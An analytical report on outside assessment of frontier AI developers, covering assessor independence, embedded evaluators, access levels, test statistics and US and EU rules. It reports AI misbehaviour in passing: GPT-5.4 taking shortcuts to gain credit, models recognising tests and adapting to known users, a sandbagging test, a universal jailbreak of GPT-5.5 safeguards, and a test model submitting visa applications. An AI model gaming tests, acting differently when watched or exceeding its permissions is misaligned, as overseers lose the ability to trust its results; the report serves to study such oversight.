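METR's main vulnerability is that developers can withdraw its access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a newsletter by SE Gyges (2026), concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. An assessor that loses access to a leading developer loses much of what makes its work valuable to donors, readers and potential recruits. That risk can influence how an assessor words a criticism, even if nobody makes a threat.

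SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR deserves credit for disclosing the conflict of interest, but the conflict remains.

Shared beliefs can also bias assessors. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many of its members worry a great deal about AI catastrophes. An assessor from this community might be lenient with friends at a developer, or might be too quick to see signs of the danger it expects. An outsider would struggle to tell which effect was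 stronger.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they were trained. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not its competitors did.

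The case for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that many dangers arise before a model is finished or depend on how the company uses it internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier. An evaluator who only receives a finished model also can't tell whether the company monitors all its agents, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

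Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that other industries, such as nuclear power, banking and meat production, already have assessors on site. They also argue that embedding can be more secure than remote review, because evaluators can examine sensitive systems without taking the information away.

#### The right to publish

Under Amodei's terms, evaluators would be free to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

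Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that a company whose first proposal includes a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Chiodo's objection goes too far, because some details about a model's weaknesses would help criminals, and a developer that couldn't protect any secrets would probably refuse to let evaluators in. Edwards has the better argument. "Proprietary" can describe almost anything about how a company builds its models, and an unfavourable finding will often rest on proprietary evidence, so the company could leave the finding unchanged but remove the evidence for it.

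METR's November assessment is a mild example. It was heavily redacted, so readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument. There is no sign that Anthropic was trying to hide bad news, and the company had a plausible reason to keep the details from competitors, since METR was studying how it had become faster.

Cotra argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. On that view, redacting a report harms other researchers as well as its readers, because those researchers can't learn which kinds of evidence were informative.

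A veto over publication is worse than redaction, because it can mislead the public even when every assessor is honest. Suppose five careful assessors work independently, and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw in a model. The chance that at least one of them misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A developer that could commission all five and publish only the most favorable report would usually have one that doesn't mention the flaw.

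*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a similar case with benchmarks. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. In simulations by Singh and colleagues (2025), testing 20 versions raised the expected best score by about 50 points. This advantage comes from choosing which score to publish, so it can arise even when the voters and the website are honest.

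Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and state whether any redaction is material to their conclusions. The developer should have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. METR's November terms already gave it the right to disclose redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. There is still no one to settle disputes over redactions. A third party with permission to see the redacted text could decide whether publishing it would be dangerous or would only inconvenience the company.

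#### The badge and the desk

Chiodo and Edwards also worry about assessors who share an office with the company they assess. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the staff drinks on Friday and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, since handing them a million documents is as useless as handing them none. This makes the problem hard to avoid, because an evaluator who talks to staff every day will learn more than one who doesn't, but will probably also come to like some of them.

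Bank supervisors face the same problem, even though they have much more power. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, includes comments from Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on banking regulation at the University of Wyoming. Hill acknowledges that after a crisis, people often accuse supervisors of having been too close to the banks. The evaluators Amodei proposes would lack the supervisors' legal powers. Hill thinks evaluators look a lot like an internal compliance department if the AI company chooses them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions.

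#### What companies have set up since

METR's earlier work inside Anthropic and OpenAI had been short and narrow. Since Amodei's essay, the arrangements have become larger and less temporary:

- On 18 September, Anthropic announced the partnership with Accenture, led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business.
- On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and had begun discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.
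- OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also committed to employee-like access for independent evaluators, according to Charnock and colleagues. Apollo said in late September that it had taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the METR team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The team is about a sixth of the staff METR had in August, so METR would have to find other work for a large part of its organisation if Anthropic ended the arrangement. This is another reason to worry about access that a developer can withdraw.

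*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) calls the access permanent, but it rests on a voluntary promise by Anthropic. A law would make the access harder to withdraw. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation on frontier AI.

### Would public assessors be more independent?

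A government institute doesn't depend on developers for fees or future contracts, and it can also build expertise. The AI Security Institute says that since November 2023 it has built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world.

Publicly funded assessors answer to a government, though. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. A government may resist a finding that a company should slow down if it wants its country's companies to beat foreign rivals, or be too eager for an adverse finding if it is in a dispute with the company.

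Public institutes can also depend on developers' goodwill. A company that voluntarily gives an institute access to test its models can withdraw that access as easily as it could from a nonprofit. Public funding removes the need for developers' fees, but without a legal right of access, an institute still depends on developers' permission, which may be the stronger form of dependence.

Using both government and non-government assessors is probably safer than relying on one kind. A White House office has less influence over METR than over federal staff, and Anthropic has less influence over a British institute than over an evaluator it pays. If both kinds of assessor reach the same finding, it is harder to dismiss as a favour to anyone.

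### Remedies and their costs

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. This needn't cost developers more than they already expect to spend. The $1 billion Anthropic expects to spend over five years comes to $200 million a year. If all of it went to salaries, it could employ nearly 400 people at $503,000 each, the highest salary METR was offering in August. That is more than ten times as many people as METR employed at the time. The shortage is of qualified people rather than money, and a pooled fund wouldn't make it worse.

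A pooled fund would have to choose the assessors itself, because developers who picked their own could still reward lenient ones with more work. Contributions also couldn't stay voluntary for long, since a company that disliked a report could stop paying. A compulsory levy would solve this, but it would need legislation, and someone would have to decide which companies must pay and how much. Charging only the largest developers would be simplest, and would spare small companies that pose little danger.

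Random assignment costs little money but could waste expertise. Sending cyberattack specialists to examine a claim about biology would make the review more independent but much less useful. A fund could instead choose the first assessor for its skills and the second by lottery to check a sample of the first one's work. The first assessor would know that its work might be checked, which was also part of the pressure on Gujarat's auditors.

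The main remedy for friendships between assessors and a developer's staff is to rotate the assessors. Replacing an entire organisation would be difficult, because newcomers need months to learn the developer's systems and the developer has to trust another group with its secrets. It makes more sense to rotate individuals. A team of six that replaced one person every two months would turn over completely in a year, and it would always include someone who remembered what the company had promised months earlier.

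Strict rules about past employment would exclude the most experts, because so many qualified people have worked for a frontier company. A narrower rule could keep people from reviewing their own former teams or holding shares in the company, while letting them assess its competitors.

Guaranteed access would help an assessor that already refuses fees more than any of these changes would. It would take some of developers' staff time and create some risk of leaks, but it wouldn't reduce the number of qualified assessors. Charnock and colleagues suggest a workable rule under which a developer must give evaluators the information they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and must tell them that reason. If the evaluators could also make each refusal public, a developer would find it harder to punish an unwelcome report by quietly withdrawing access.

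## How much can a technical review establish?

Guaranteed access helps an assessor only if it covers the right things. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the word. Which access is appropriate depends on what the assessor wants to be able to claim.

### What the assessor can see

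In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to study it, then combine the three into access levels (ALs).

| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black box" | Send prompts, read answers and written reasoning, use versions without safety training, switch off filters | Outline of the training data and safeguards, the model's standing instructions, the developer's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
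| AL2, "grey box" | Also retrain the model on the assessor's data and see how probable each possible next word is | Also a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white box" | Also inspect and change the calculations inside the model | Also full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data, safeguard settings | More than 20 business days |

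At AL1, an assessor can say whether a dangerous ability appeared with the prompts they had time to try. That is enough to find obvious problems, but another assessor with better prompts might get a different result.

AL2 supports a stronger claim because the assessor can retrain the model to bring out an ability it normally doesn't show. Seeing the model's output probabilities also saves a lot of work. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, an assessor who can only read answers needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An assessor who can see the probabilities can often calculate how likely the answer is, if it is short.

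At AL3, an assessor can look inside the model for signs that it is hiding an ability, and can compare the developer's published results with the full records. This level is particularly useful for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, because prompting alone is unlikely to find the trigger. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

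Real engagements often don't fit a single level. METR had half of AL1's minimum time with Claude Mythos 5.1, but more internal information than AL1 requires. The outside evaluators of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had only a week. Extra information can make a short review more productive, but only up to a point, because an assessor won't get through thousands of pages in a working week.

### How much the assessor takes on trust

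An assessor can know a model well and still know little about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At higher levels, auditors check more of the company for themselves and rely less on what it tells them.

| Level | What auditors see | A claim they could support | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
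| AAL-1, a few weeks | The model from outside, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, months | Also some of the model's internals, samples of logs, safety records, staff in several departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when auditors repeated them, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in anything they didn't sample, and secret training runs |
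| AAL-3, years | Also all models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | The company has done no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, continuous | Also the hardware and the buildings, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even if it tried to cheat | Completely new ways to cheat, and hardware that somebody tampered with before delivery |

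Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January they considered AAL-1 the best of current practice and wanted the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began quickly.

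The example claims also shift from what a system can do, at AAL-1, to mostly what a company did, at the higher levels. An AAL-4 audit could establish that a developer hid nothing, but the developer and its auditors could still be wrong about whether the model is dangerous if the developer's tests were flawed.

### The security case for limits

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the whole model and can remove its safeguards. In February 2023, Meta gave its model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

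*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the security case. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. They held three workshops with evaluators, AI companies and security specialists, and produced a matrix that rates eight kinds of access against risks such as theft, tampering and accidental leaks. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access.

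They consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. They rate it high-risk for tampering, bypassing safeguards, enabling real-world harm and letting an intruder stay in the system after the review ends. They rate read-only access to the internals high-risk for theft and accidental leaks. Even ordinary prompting is rated high-risk for bypassing safeguards, since an attacker can learn a lot from watching what a model refuses.

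These ratings come from expert discussion and published research, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the real incidents they cite did not involve evaluators. Stolen assessor logins are a real risk, though, as the theft of METR's access key showed.

The matrix supports matching protections to each kind of access more than it supports refusing access altogether. An assessor can study how a chatbot answers medical questions without altering its weights. Finding out what criminals could do by retraining the model requires retraining it, which an assessor could do in an isolated environment with an account that expires automatically.

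Hurel and colleagues suggest that contracts ban "distillation-style" data logging to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers. This protection could get in the way of a review, because assessors need to keep transcripts to defend their findings. A ban on *training* with the transcripts would protect the developer and let assessors keep their evidence.

### Secrets on both sides

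Several technical methods could let an assessor study a model without taking its secrets away:

- With a controlled interface, the assessor sends an analysis to the developer's servers and gets back the result, so the weights never leave the building.
- A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer's hardware. It could run an assessor's test on a developer's model while keeping each side's material hidden from the other.
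- A zero-knowledge proof lets somebody prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer might use one to prove that a score came from a particular model.

Controlled interfaces are the easiest to use now. Charnock and colleagues think the more elaborate methods probably need to become more efficient at large computations before anyone can rely on them widely. Enclaves also still require all parties to be online at once.

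*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which the assessor and the developer each need information that the other wants to keep private. If a developer sees an assessor's test questions, the questions can end up in the training data of its next model, which might then pass by remembering the answers. Even a developer that sees only the scoring method can build a model to score well. Partly for this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept the fully hidden set back.

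Bucknall and colleagues argue that current methods neglect the assessor's privacy. A controlled interface, for example, protects the weights by sending all the assessor's questions through the developer's computers, where the developer can see them. But complete secrecy would also be a problem, because a developer that disputes a bad result has a fair claim to see the questions behind it. An assessor could publish a sample of its questions afterwards and stop using the published ones.

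### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose that an assessor has all the access they want. They run 300 independent trials of a health chatbot, and it never gives dangerous advice. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

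If a system passes 300 independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is just under 1%. If the rate were any higher, the chance of 300 clean trials would be less than 5%. For *n* clean trials, the bound is approximately 3/*n*, which gives 1% here.

If people use the chatbot a million times a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 clean trials can't show that. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the assessor would need about three million clean trials.

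Even the 1% bound depends on several assumptions, and real tests often break them.

The trials have to be independent. An assessor might write ten medical cases and reword each 30 times. If the chatbot's mistakes depend on the case and not on the wording, the assessor has effectively run only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%.

Evaluations also have to resemble real use. The UK AI Security Institute studied how people ask whether they are talking to an AI. People's questions varied far more than machine-generated ones, and were less direct when a blunt question might offend, as on a dating site. The institute concluded that evaluations built on artificial questions will systematically underestimate how much users vary.

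The upper bound holds only if the assessor notices every failure. If the doctor or software marking the answers catches only half of the dangerous ones, the bound doubles to about 2%.

An average can also hide a failure that affects only a few people. If one conversation in 200 is in Welsh and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in half of those, its overall failure rate is 0.25%, and 300 randomly chosen conversations would have a 47% chance of including no failures. The assessor could then correctly report that the failure rate is below 1% without having found the problem in Welsh.

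Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody is trying to make the system fail. Attackers search for a method that works and then reuse it. When the British institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single pattern that bypassed the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. A low failure rate with ordinary users offers little protection once an attacker has such a pattern.

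### Tests that are too weak

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability being tested or because the assessor didn't bring it out. The second problem, weak elicitation, has become more serious now that models work as agents. Their results depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry after a mistake.

A test's result also depends on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test in which the British institute had models attack simulated computer networks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. An assessor who stopped at 10 million would have judged the models much less capable. When performance is still rising at the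 end of a test, OpenAI recommends calling the result a lower bound, since nobody knows how much further it would have risen.

A low success rate isn't necessarily reassuring either. If an attack works once in 50 attempts and each attempt costs $20, a success costs about $1,000 on average, which many criminals would consider cheap. OpenAI therefore suggests reporting the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate when attackers can make repeated attempts.

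The right harness depends on the question. To compare two models, an assessor should usually give both the same tools and budget. To find out the most a model can do, the assessor should use whatever setup works best for that model. A fair comparison can therefore seriously underestimate how dangerous each model is.

### Tests that measure something else

A model can score well on some tests without using the ability they are meant to measure. METR estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model could complete at a given reliability. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had sometimes used shortcuts to get credit without doing the intended work. Counting only legitimate successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

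Other faults can push the score in either direction. A model may have seen the answers in training, which makes it look more capable than it is. A refusal can look like a lack of ability. A task with a missing file may be impossible, and an assessor who doesn't check will record it as the model's failure. OpenAI wants evaluators to review samples for such problems every time they run a test.

Tests of a model's intentions are also difficult because the model may know it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told evaluators it thought they were testing it and asked them to be honest about what they were doing. Apollo Research found low rates of deception in that model but could not rule out that the rates were low partly because the model knew it was being tested.

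Apollo later tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. It led the model to believe that a high score might make the developer remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of these runs, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control runs. The result is good evidence that the model didn't sandbag in this test, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it believed nobody was watching.

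### Models that recognise the user

A model may also adapt to who it thinks it is talking to. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this in *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the AI research organisation Transluce in August 2026. They worked mainly with Claude Code, which can include the user's email address in the text the model reads.

Researchers created 280 user profiles, 70 in each of four groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude then did four tasks in which the user's identity should have made no direct difference. It predicted its own behaviour in moral dilemmas, estimated its chances of solving hard problems, graded answers and responded to borderline requests.

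With the well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a hard problem. Its grades were on average 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. These differences are small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

Some individuals' profiles had much larger effects. One researcher's profile lowered Claude's confidence in its own behaviour by 5 percentage points and made it 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Another well-known person's profile made it 14 points more likely to do so. Only 23 of the 280 profiles were of AI safety researchers, but they accounted for eight of the ten largest overall effects.

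The effect also appeared in models other than Claude. Zhong and colleagues tried the first researcher's profile on 24 models from six families, and 22 reported lower confidence than with ordinary users. The difference was statistically significant for 16.

Reading the models' reasoning would rarely have revealed this. In the main experiment, Claude's reasoning mentioned recognising the user in only 0.84% of the trials that Zhong and colleagues checked, though for these models they could see only a summary of the reasoning. Some older models mentioned recognising the user far more often.

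The study covered a narrow set of tasks, and Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in them. The findings still matter for outside reviews because assessors are often the kind of people models recognise. A safety researcher who tests a model from a work account may see slightly different behaviour from what a patient or a criminal would see. Using fictional names doesn't fully solve the problem, because the tests would miss any behaviour that appears only with real, important people. Assessors could run part of each test under several identities and compare the results, but they would need some privacy from both the model and its developer.

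### Changes after the review

A review applies to the version the assessor examined, and a developer may release a different one. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a company could have a commercial incentive to submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more useful one. Honest developers also change their models, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change a good deal during the 20 business days they want assessors to have. A longer review may therefore be more thorough but describe an older version.

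Giving each version a unique label would help. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, the label can be an arbitrary code that reveals nothing about how the model works. Someone still has to check that the label is accurate, which is part of an AAL-2 audit.

The model can also stay the same while the system around it changes. A chatbot that was safe when it could only answer questions may become dangerous once it can book treatment or search the internet. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit to list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and those conclusions to lapse automatically when a key condition fails. This is more useful than a fixed expiry date, because a model might change ten times in one month and then not at all for the next six months.

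### Would other experts agree?

Two competent reviewers may judge even good evidence differently. The best data on this come from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that twice had separate committees review the same papers.

Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the review process for the 2014 NeurIPS conference, sent about a tenth of submissions to two committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). Of the 166 papers that completed the experiment, the committees disagreed about 43, or 26%. Committees that accepted papers at random would have disagreed about roughly 36%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but they had only 22 in common.

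*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. This time the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35.1% expected by chance. A second committee would still have rejected about half of the papers that the first one accepted.

Cortes and Lawrence also studied why the 2014 reviewers disagreed. Their statistical model split each score into the paper's quality as reviewers generally saw it, the reviewer's overall harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. After they removed the effect of harshness or generosity, about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

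These percentages don't apply to reviews of AI systems. A conference accepts only a limited share of papers, so small differences of opinion decide whether many decent papers near the cut-off are accepted. Its reviewers also judge whether work is new and interesting, which someone assessing an AI system can ignore. METR's reviewers spend weeks on one report and can question the developer, while a conference reviewer handles several papers at once.

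Other lessons probably carry over. Some of the disagreements in 2021 arose because only one committee noticed an error. The same could easily happen with a risk report, and a reader who sees only one review wouldn't know. The two committees also raised ethical concerns about mostly different papers, with only three in common. This suggests that when a Canadian department asks a single reviewer for an ethical assessment, the result may depend a good deal on which reviewer it picks.

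A second review helps most if it is independent. If each of two reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is only 4%. But reviewers who trained together, read the same papers and rely on the same information from the developer will tend to miss the same things, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by counting their references and so agree perfectly, although their decisions are worthless.

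### Finding a flaw without proving safety

A defender of technical review can argue that a review can be useful without proving a system safe, because finding a flaw is often much easier than showing that there are none.

The NeurIPS evidence fits this reply. Among the 414 papers accepted in 2014, reviewers' scores had essentially no correlation with later citations, but among rejected papers, higher scores did go with more citations. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. In a safety review, identifying poor work matters more than identifying good work.

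Statistical testing is also better at showing that failures are too common than at showing that they are extremely rare. If the health chatbot gave dangerous advice in nine of 300 representative trials, the assessor could say with 95% confidence that its failure rate was at least 1.5%. At a million uses a day, that would be at least 15,000 failures, and the developer could no longer claim that such failures were extremely rare. If none of the 300 trials had produced dangerous advice, the result would have done little to show whether that claim was true.

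Failures can support an estimate of how often a model fails only if they come from representative trials. Anthropic advises caution about the failure rates in its own automated audits, because the audits search for interesting failures and adapt their scenarios to particular models. A failure found this way proves that the model can go wrong but is weak evidence of how often it will.

A reviewer can also show that an argument is bad without knowing whether its conclusion is true, as METR did in May with Anthropic's staff survey. The developer can then see what evidence to collect next, and everyone else can judge how much to trust the report in the meantime.

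A flawed safety argument doesn't show that a model is dangerous, however, and METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion on other grounds. An argument can also be unsound even if one team finds no flaw in it. How much a flawed argument should count against a release depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, a review that refutes its argument is a reason to wait. The developer could accept the same review in full and still release the model if critics had to show that it was dangerous.

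## What happens after an adverse finding?

Suppose that, ten days before a release, an outside assessor finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and makes it write working attacks on hospital computers. Under nearly all the rules in force in December 2026, the developer decides whether to fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead. The rules differ mainly in who else learns of the finding and what consequences the developer faces for ignoring it.

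### The rules side by side

The two federal arrangements in the United States are voluntary. California, New York and Illinois have binding laws, and in Europe a voluntary code of practice supplements a binding law. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a summary of new state laws by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes this requirement but mentions no penalty.

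| Rules | Who assesses | Who receives the result | Who can stop or change a release | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | An outside auditor or evaluator that the company hires | A committee of the company's own board | The company | None in law |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | The developer, and researchers "as appropriate" | The developer | None |
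| California SB 53, since January 2026 | The developer, which discloses how it uses outside assessors | The public; a state office for incidents | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | The public; the state for incidents | The developer | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | The developer, and the public under the act's publication rules | The developer | None listed by Transparency Coalition |
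| EU code of practice and AI Act | Outside evaluators, with exemptions | The EU's AI Office | The developer, and the European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promised four layers of control:

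1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

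The fourth layer is the most useful for follow-up because it makes particular people responsible. If the assessor reports the hospital prompt to the committee, its members can't reply that the matter belongs to another department. Directors also have power inside a company, including over its chief executive.

But they are still the company's directors, and none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the public or the government about a finding. The committee could decide that a partial fix was enough, and outsiders might never learn about the problem.

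The auditor's task is also narrow. The accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, has the auditor check "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended. If it designed its filter to catch only requests for biological weapons, the filter would be operating as intended even while the model wrote attacks on hospitals. A conscientious auditor would report this anyway, but the job as described doesn't require looking for it.

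Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The text leaves room for both views, since it allows that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time and commits the companies to them either way.

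A public promise can have some legal weight even without a new law, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that mislead consumers. A company that announced an outside audit and never commissioned one might face such a suit, but one that commissioned the audit and ignored the results would be much harder to catch, since the results go to its own board.

#### The December deadlines

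The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the commitments:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls.
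- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

These dates are in an awkward order, because auditors need a standard to check against and the companies may hire them a month before the standards have to exist. This needn't be a serious problem, since the auditors could use that month to learn the systems or criticise the draft standards. The lack of later deadlines is worse. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have no deadline for responding to them either.

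Six companies also have only four weeks to find auditors, who are scarce. Anthropic already has evaluators inside the company, but a company starting from nothing may be tempted to hire a large consultancy that can sign quickly and learn the subject later.

#### The task force's warning

The task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, has used stronger language than the accord. In October its leaders warned AI companies that they would not put up with late reports, "inadequate corrective action" or a refusal to accept responsibility. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

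"Inadequate corrective action" is the right concern after an adverse finding, but the task force has not defined it or set a penalty for it, and it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system through which companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). The hospital prompt would be a jailbreak, so the system could close one of the accord's gaps by ensuring that someone outside the company hears about it.

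The task force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days after that meeting, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Until then, its leverage is informal. A company that wants federal contracts or the president's goodwill may well do what the task force asks, but nobody can use a published rule to predict those requests.

### Government testing before release

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, created another way a developer could receive an adverse finding (Executive Office of the President, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

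The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before it shares the model with other trusted partners. The government and the developer can then choose together which partners get it early, so that hospitals or banks, for example, can repair their defences first.

If the government found the hospital prompt during those 30 days, it could warn the developer and help hospitals prepare. It couldn't use the order to delay the release, because the order expressly rules out authorising any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. The tests cover only cyberattacks, so the developer of a model that was dangerous in biology might receive no warning.

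The same order sets up a more complete process for flaws in ordinary software, with a clearinghouse that finds and confirms vulnerabilities, decides which are most urgent, and coordinates the distribution of patches. The order gives nobody the comparable job of following a flaw in a model until it is fixed.

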